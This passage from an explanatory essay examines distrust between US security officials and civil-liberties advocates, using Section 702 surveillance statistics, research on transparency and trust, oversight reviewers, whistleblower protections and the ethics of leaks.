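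A statute would settle the question of legal authority that Protect Democracy could not get answered. It would make the process open only if it also dealt with De Mooy's other points, including published criteria, written reasons, an appeal and an expiry date. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Developers had been releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months, so many models could go through the unpublished framework before any new law replaced it.

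## Why do security officials and civil-liberties advocates distrust each other, and what earns trust?

Security officials and civil-liberties advocates argue over nearly every secret power, and each group can point to real cases where the other was wrong. None of the bills before Congress would by itself make anyone trust the officials who carried it out.

### The grievances

Civil-liberties advocates' reasons for distrust start with the findings of a Senate committee, chaired by Frank Church, that began investigating the intelligence agencies in 1975. It found that the CIA had opened about 215,000 letters passing through New York over twenty years, and that three telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of millions of private telegrams. The FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he read as a suggestion to kill himself.

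False denials and the misuse of surveillance powers have added to the distrust. When Senator Feinstein accused the CIA in 2014 of searching Senate staff computers, its director, John Brennan, replied that nothing could be further from the truth, and later had to apologise. More recently, the FBI misused Section 702, the foreign surveillance programme. The Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026) lists baseless searches for the messages of protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

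Advocates also complain that officials come to use security powers for other purposes. The Patriot Act let investigators search a home and tell the owner later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation counted 11,129 requests under this power in the 2013 fiscal year, of which 51 concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. Officials broke no rule, because the Act never limited the power to terrorism, but fear of terrorism had got the Act passed.

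Security officials remember leaks that were followed by serious harm. In December 1975, gunmen killed Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief in Athens, a month after a local newspaper had printed his name and address. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the NSA. Attackers built one of them into the WannaCry worm, which disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts the following month. Advocates draw a different lesson from WannaCry, because the NSA had used the underlying flaw for years before warning Microsoft.

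Officials also say that reforms slow urgent work. An FBI agent who wants to search Section 702 data for an American must now write a justification and get a lawyer's approval. In the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), several witnesses feared that agents were skipping searches they should run. They spoke of "audit fatigue" and of "FISA jail", the penalties for a faulty search. The evidence for this is thin, because none of the witnesses who run searches admitted to being reluctant, and nobody had studied why the number of searches fell. The law also waives prior approval when a search could help avert a threat to life.

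Security officials also complain that critics dismiss dangers the critics cannot see. Stewart Baker, a former NSA general counsel, told Congress in January 2026 that "no one denies" the value of Section 702, according to NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance* (2026). But Masnick and Cushing (2026), in *backdoor searches*, a collection of Techdirt posts, reject the claim that the power is necessary against terrorism and say officials never offer evidence for it.

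Officials could give examples of surveillance working, but these can show adversaries what to avoid. George Barnes, a former deputy director of the NSA, says in CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) that he understood the need to release examples but found it frustrating for this reason. In 2026 the administration said Section 702 had helped stop an attack on a Taylor Swift concert two years earlier, but outsiders can't tell whether other intelligence would have been enough.

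### One set of numbers, two readings

Security officials and civil-liberties advocates ought to find it easier to agree on figures than on successes that are kept secret. The table gives the government's count of FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data, from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General and ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026).

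| Year to November | Searches | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 | |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | One investigation of foreign cyberattacks caused most of the increase |
| 2022 | 119,383 | Searches now left out Section 702 data unless the agent asked for it |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Lawyers had to approve every batch of searches from September |
| 2024 | 5,518 | From April, every search for an American needed approval |
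| 2025 | 7,413 | The FBI switched off a disputed filter, then restored it with changes |

ODNI's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* highlights a 94 percent drop in FBI queries of Americans' data since 2022. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026) compares 2025 with the year before. Both are right, except that the rise was 34 percent, not the 35 percent in the headline.

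The counting rules complicate any comparison. Starting with its 2022 figures, the FBI has removed duplicates, so a phone number counts once a year however many agents look it up. Under the old method, the 2022 total would have been 204,090. Batches, however, inflate the count, because if an agent runs 50 searches together and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. One person can also account for ten searches if the FBI looks up ten of their phone numbers and email addresses. The total therefore doesn't measure how many Americans the FBI looked up or how often.

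The main dispute is about searches that nobody counted. An agent reading a foreign target's messages could open a list of the people in contact with that target, pick one, and see only that person's messages. The rules required a written reason and, from April 2024, a lawyer's approval to type an American's name into the search box, but not to pick the same name from the list.

Justice Department lawyers learned of this filter in about August 2024. They told the surveillance court in February 2025, and the FBI switched the filter off in March, according to Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre* (2026). The FBI later restored a modified version. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that this version records each use as several separate searches, so part of the rise in 2025 may reflect better counting. The Brennan Center replies that the court's secret March 2026 opinion reportedly criticised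 similar filters in use at the NSA and CIA as well as the FBI, which would mean the 2025 totals are incomplete too.

Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told CyberScoop that the filter searches clearly met the legal definition and that the FBI had decided not to count them. Glenn Gerstell, the former NSA general counsel, called the fall in searches dramatic. He thought most filter searches would have been lawful because they narrowed the results of a lawful search, but he conceded that nobody has the data to check.

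Compliance rates have the same gap, because they leave out any search that the FBI never logged as one. Justice Department lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches from the year after the 2024 reform and found that 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6 percent. The 127 included 37 typing errors and 18 searches that lacked a sufficient factual basis. The inspector general relied on the lawyers' judgments instead of checking individual searches, and declined to conclude that the FBI's problems were over. In 2026 the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told a hearing that searches were "over 99 percent compliant", as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*

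The fall since 2021 is probably real, because most of it followed a change that would clearly cause one: agents had to ask for Section 702 data instead of getting it automatically. The compliance rate is less certain, because abuse would be hardest to notice in the searches that weren't counted. The gap need not come from bad faith, since EPIC's *DOJ Report Highlights Disagreements Between FBI, DOJ on Key FISA Processes* (2022) describes FBI lawyers and their Justice Department overseers disagreeing over basic definitions years earlier. Publishing how often agents use the filters would settle part of the argument and reveal almost nothing to a foreign target. Advocates also want an estimate of how many Americans' messages the programme collects. Kia Hamadanchy of the American Civil Liberties Union told Shutt, a States Newsroom reporter, that administrations of both parties had refused to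 give one.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in Section 702 has changed more than the facts about it have. NEPM reports that Darrell Issa, a Republican who opposed renewal in 2024, came to think the reforms were working once his party held the White House. Jamie Raskin, a Democrat who had voted for renewal, began to organise against it. President Trump, once a fierce critic, asked for an extension with no changes.

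The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures and later work, separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude people take towards a person or institution, while trustworthiness is that person or institution's competence, honesty and reliability in the matter at hand. O'Neill argues that officials should not aim to "rebuild trust", because more trust in a dishonest agency would do harm. In her view, people should trust the trustworthy and no one else, so they need evidence they can use to tell who is trustworthy.

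By this standard, Issa and Raskin weren't necessarily being hypocritical, because a power that depends on the restraint of whoever holds it deserves less trust when someone less restrained takes over. But if they changed their minds only because their own party had gained or lost office, they weren't judging trustworthiness.

O'Neill also doubts that publishing more information is enough to earn trust. Too many figures can mislead readers, and people who expect their words to be published may write to protect themselves. People give better evidence that they can be trusted when they agree to lose something if they fail, as a shop does when it promises refunds. An agency does something similar when it lets an outsider it can't control publish a verdict on its work.

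### What a reviewer's approval is worth

A reviewer's approval of a secret programme is weaker evidence that the programme is sound if the reviewer would probably have approved an unsound one too. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of 200 secret programmes are sound and 100 are unsound. A reviewer close to the agency approves 95 of the sound programmes and 70 of the unsound ones, so approval raises the chance that a programme is sound from 50 percent to about 58 percent (95 out of 165). A more independent reviewer approves 90 sound programmes and 20 unsound ones, so approval raises the chance to about 82 percent (90 out of 110).

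| Reviewer | Approves if sound | Approves if unsound | Chance it is sound after approval | Chance it is sound after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the agency | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |
| Independent | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Sceptics' nominee | 60% | 5% | 92% | 30% |

The independent reviewer is slightly harsher on sound programmes, but their approval is far more valuable to the agency. Reviewers are also most convincing when they go against their leanings. A refusal from a reviewer friendly to the agency is therefore strong evidence against a programme, and approval from a reviewer nominated by sceptics is the strongest evidence available in its favour.

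The public has to know whether the reviewer is independent or the agency's friend. If people think the two are equally likely, approval raises the chance to only about 67 percent. So an agency can appoint an excellent reviewer and get little credit unless outsiders can see who made the appointment and how often the reviewer has refused.

People who reason correctly from the same evidence can also disagree because they started with different beliefs. An advocate who gives a programme a 20 percent chance of being sound should move to about 53 percent after the independent reviewer's approval, while an official who starts at 80 percent should move to about 95 percent.

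### Does openness make people accept decisions?

Experiments on openness mostly measure whether people trust decision-makers or accept their decisions, rather than whether that trust is deserved. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, Jenny de Fine Licht and colleagues (2014) gave participants written scenarios about representatives making decisions in schools, varying how open the process was and whether the representatives explained their decisions afterwards. Openness could raise acceptance, but carefully explaining a decision made behind closed doors generally worked as well as opening the whole process. Full openness did better only when the visible discussion came close to an ideal exchange of reasons.

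This supports publishing reasons even when the meeting has to stay closed. It is weaker evidence about secret security programmes, because school decisions carry low stakes and participants had no reason to suspect that the explanation was false. An earlier experiment by de Fine Licht (2011), on rationing in health care, suggested that openness can also reduce acceptance, perhaps because people then see the painful trade-offs. In an online experiment with 658 people, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and Albert Meijer (2014) found that the effect of openness depended on how much participants already knew and how readily they trusted government in general.

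Officials sometimes fear that admitting doubt will damage their credibility. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 participants in total. Stating the uncertainty around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the statement used words instead of a numerical range. The agencies that cut the doubts from the public version of the Iraq estimate would probably have lost little trust by leaving them in.

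Secrecy can also lead people to trust information more than they should. In three experiments on foreign policy, Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd (2014) found that people gave secret information more weight than public information, rated government documents more highly when told they had been secret, and viewed decisions more favorably when they were based on secret information. In the invented case of the AI model, the phrase "a serious security concern" might therefore persuade people partly because the details are secret.

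### Steps that could earn trust

The calculation supports letting sceptics nominate a reviewer, but nominees may simply vote for their own side. Albert Jan van den Berg studied disputes between investors and states, in which each party names one of three arbitrators. Across 34 published dissents, the losing party had named nearly every dissenter. Objections from a sceptics' nominee who always objects soon become uninformative, though a rare approval would carry great weight. The government can also block a nominee by refusing a security clearance. Advocacy groups could submit several names, and officials could be required to explain publicly if they rejected them all.

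Geoffrey Stone, a law professor and civil-liberties advocate, showed what a sceptic can contribute when President Obama put him on a five-member panel that reviewed NSA surveillance in 2013. Like the privacy board, the panel doubted the value of the telephone-records programme. But Stone also told NSA staff in a speech that he had found the agency more committed to the law than he expected. He added that citizens still should not trust the agency, because distrust keeps such power in check.

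Oversight bodies are more believable when they favour the government if they have also ruled or reported against it. ODNI disclosed that the surveillance court refused two requests in early 2025, one to use a classified surveillance technique and one to extend Section 702 to drug trafficking. The court allowed the extension in April, after the agencies tightened their rules. The refusals suggest that the court's approvals are not automatic. Similarly, the Justice Department inspector general's office had embarrassed the FBI with its findings on the Carter Page applications and the audit that followed. That record makes the office's milder 2025 report easier to believe, although the office had changed leaders by then.

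Broken promises erode trust. Attorney General Todd Blanche promised in writing that the surveillance court's March 2026 opinion would come out within the legal deadline, Mediafax reports, but it did not. In October, Senators Wyden and Schiff asked him and the director of national intelligence to name the officials responsible. They also asked why anyone should expect the administration to respect the law's other limits, which are much harder for outsiders to check than a publication date.

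Admitting errors helps most when the error looks like incompetence. Peter Kim and colleagues (2004) showed people a job applicant accused of getting a tax return wrong. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial restored more when the accusation was deliberate cheating. If evidence of guilt then appeared, however, people trusted the applicant more if he had apologised. An agency accused of spying on its overseers is therefore strongly tempted to deny it, but will lose a lot of trust if an inspector general later confirms the charge. The Justice Department handled the filter better by reporting it to the court, though only about six months after learning of it.

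Someone has to report an error before anyone can admit it. A 1998 law lets US intelligence employees take an "urgent concern" to Congress, normally through an inspector general, and later rules forbid reprisals. The protection has been unreliable. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine from Congress, although the inspector general, Michael Atkinson, had found it credible and urgent. Trump dismissed Atkinson the next year. Thomas Drake, an NSA official, complained internally about a surveillance project before he spoke to a reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies in 2010, then dropped them all when he admitted a misdemeanour.

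A better system would let employees take concerns directly to cleared congressional staff from both parties, without the agency's permission. Someone outside the agency would also decide appeals over lost clearances, because losing a clearance ends an intelligence career just as being fired does.

### Leaks as a last resort

Sagar doubts that such channels can be enough, because the overseers who receive the complaints also work in secret. He cites the Senate's inquiry into prewar intelligence on Iraq, in which investigators told Richard Kerr, a former CIA official, that they had heard of analysts under political pressure but couldn't find any. Kerr replied that maybe the analysts were "wiser than to come talk to you."

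He argues that leaks are valuable because they don't depend on the good faith of the people under suspicion. He points out that the public debates of the 2000s about warrantless wiretapping, secret prisons and harsh interrogation all began with newspaper reports. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee also learned of the wiretapping from newspaper reports.

Sagar also warns that a leaker is an unelected person who overrides elected ones. He rejects the comparison with civil disobedience because protesters who break the law accept the penalty themselves, while a leaker may endanger others. Readers can't check an anonymous source, who may have a grudge or a policy to promote. Judith Miller's reports in *The New York Times* on Iraq's supposed weapons relied on such sources and helped make the case for war. Rival journalists exposed the weakness of her reporting, which gives Sagar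 some hope that a competitive press can police itself, but they did so only after the invasion. He also sees no way to legalize leaking in general, because the state would then authorize some employees to publish what it authorizes others to classify.

In his later book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013), Sagar sets conditions for a justified disclosure. It should reveal an abuse of power, rest on clear evidence, avoid disproportionate danger to the public, and go no further than necessary, and the discloser should come forward by name. The last condition is the hardest to defend while reprisals are so likely. An official could instead give their name only to a cleared inspector or a judge, who could examine their motives without ending their career.

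The limit on danger matters most for catastrophic risks. An official who leaked the surveillance court's interpretation of a "search" would tell Americans what the law allows, but leaking the substation flaw to prove that the government was hiding something would also give attackers the means to exploit it.
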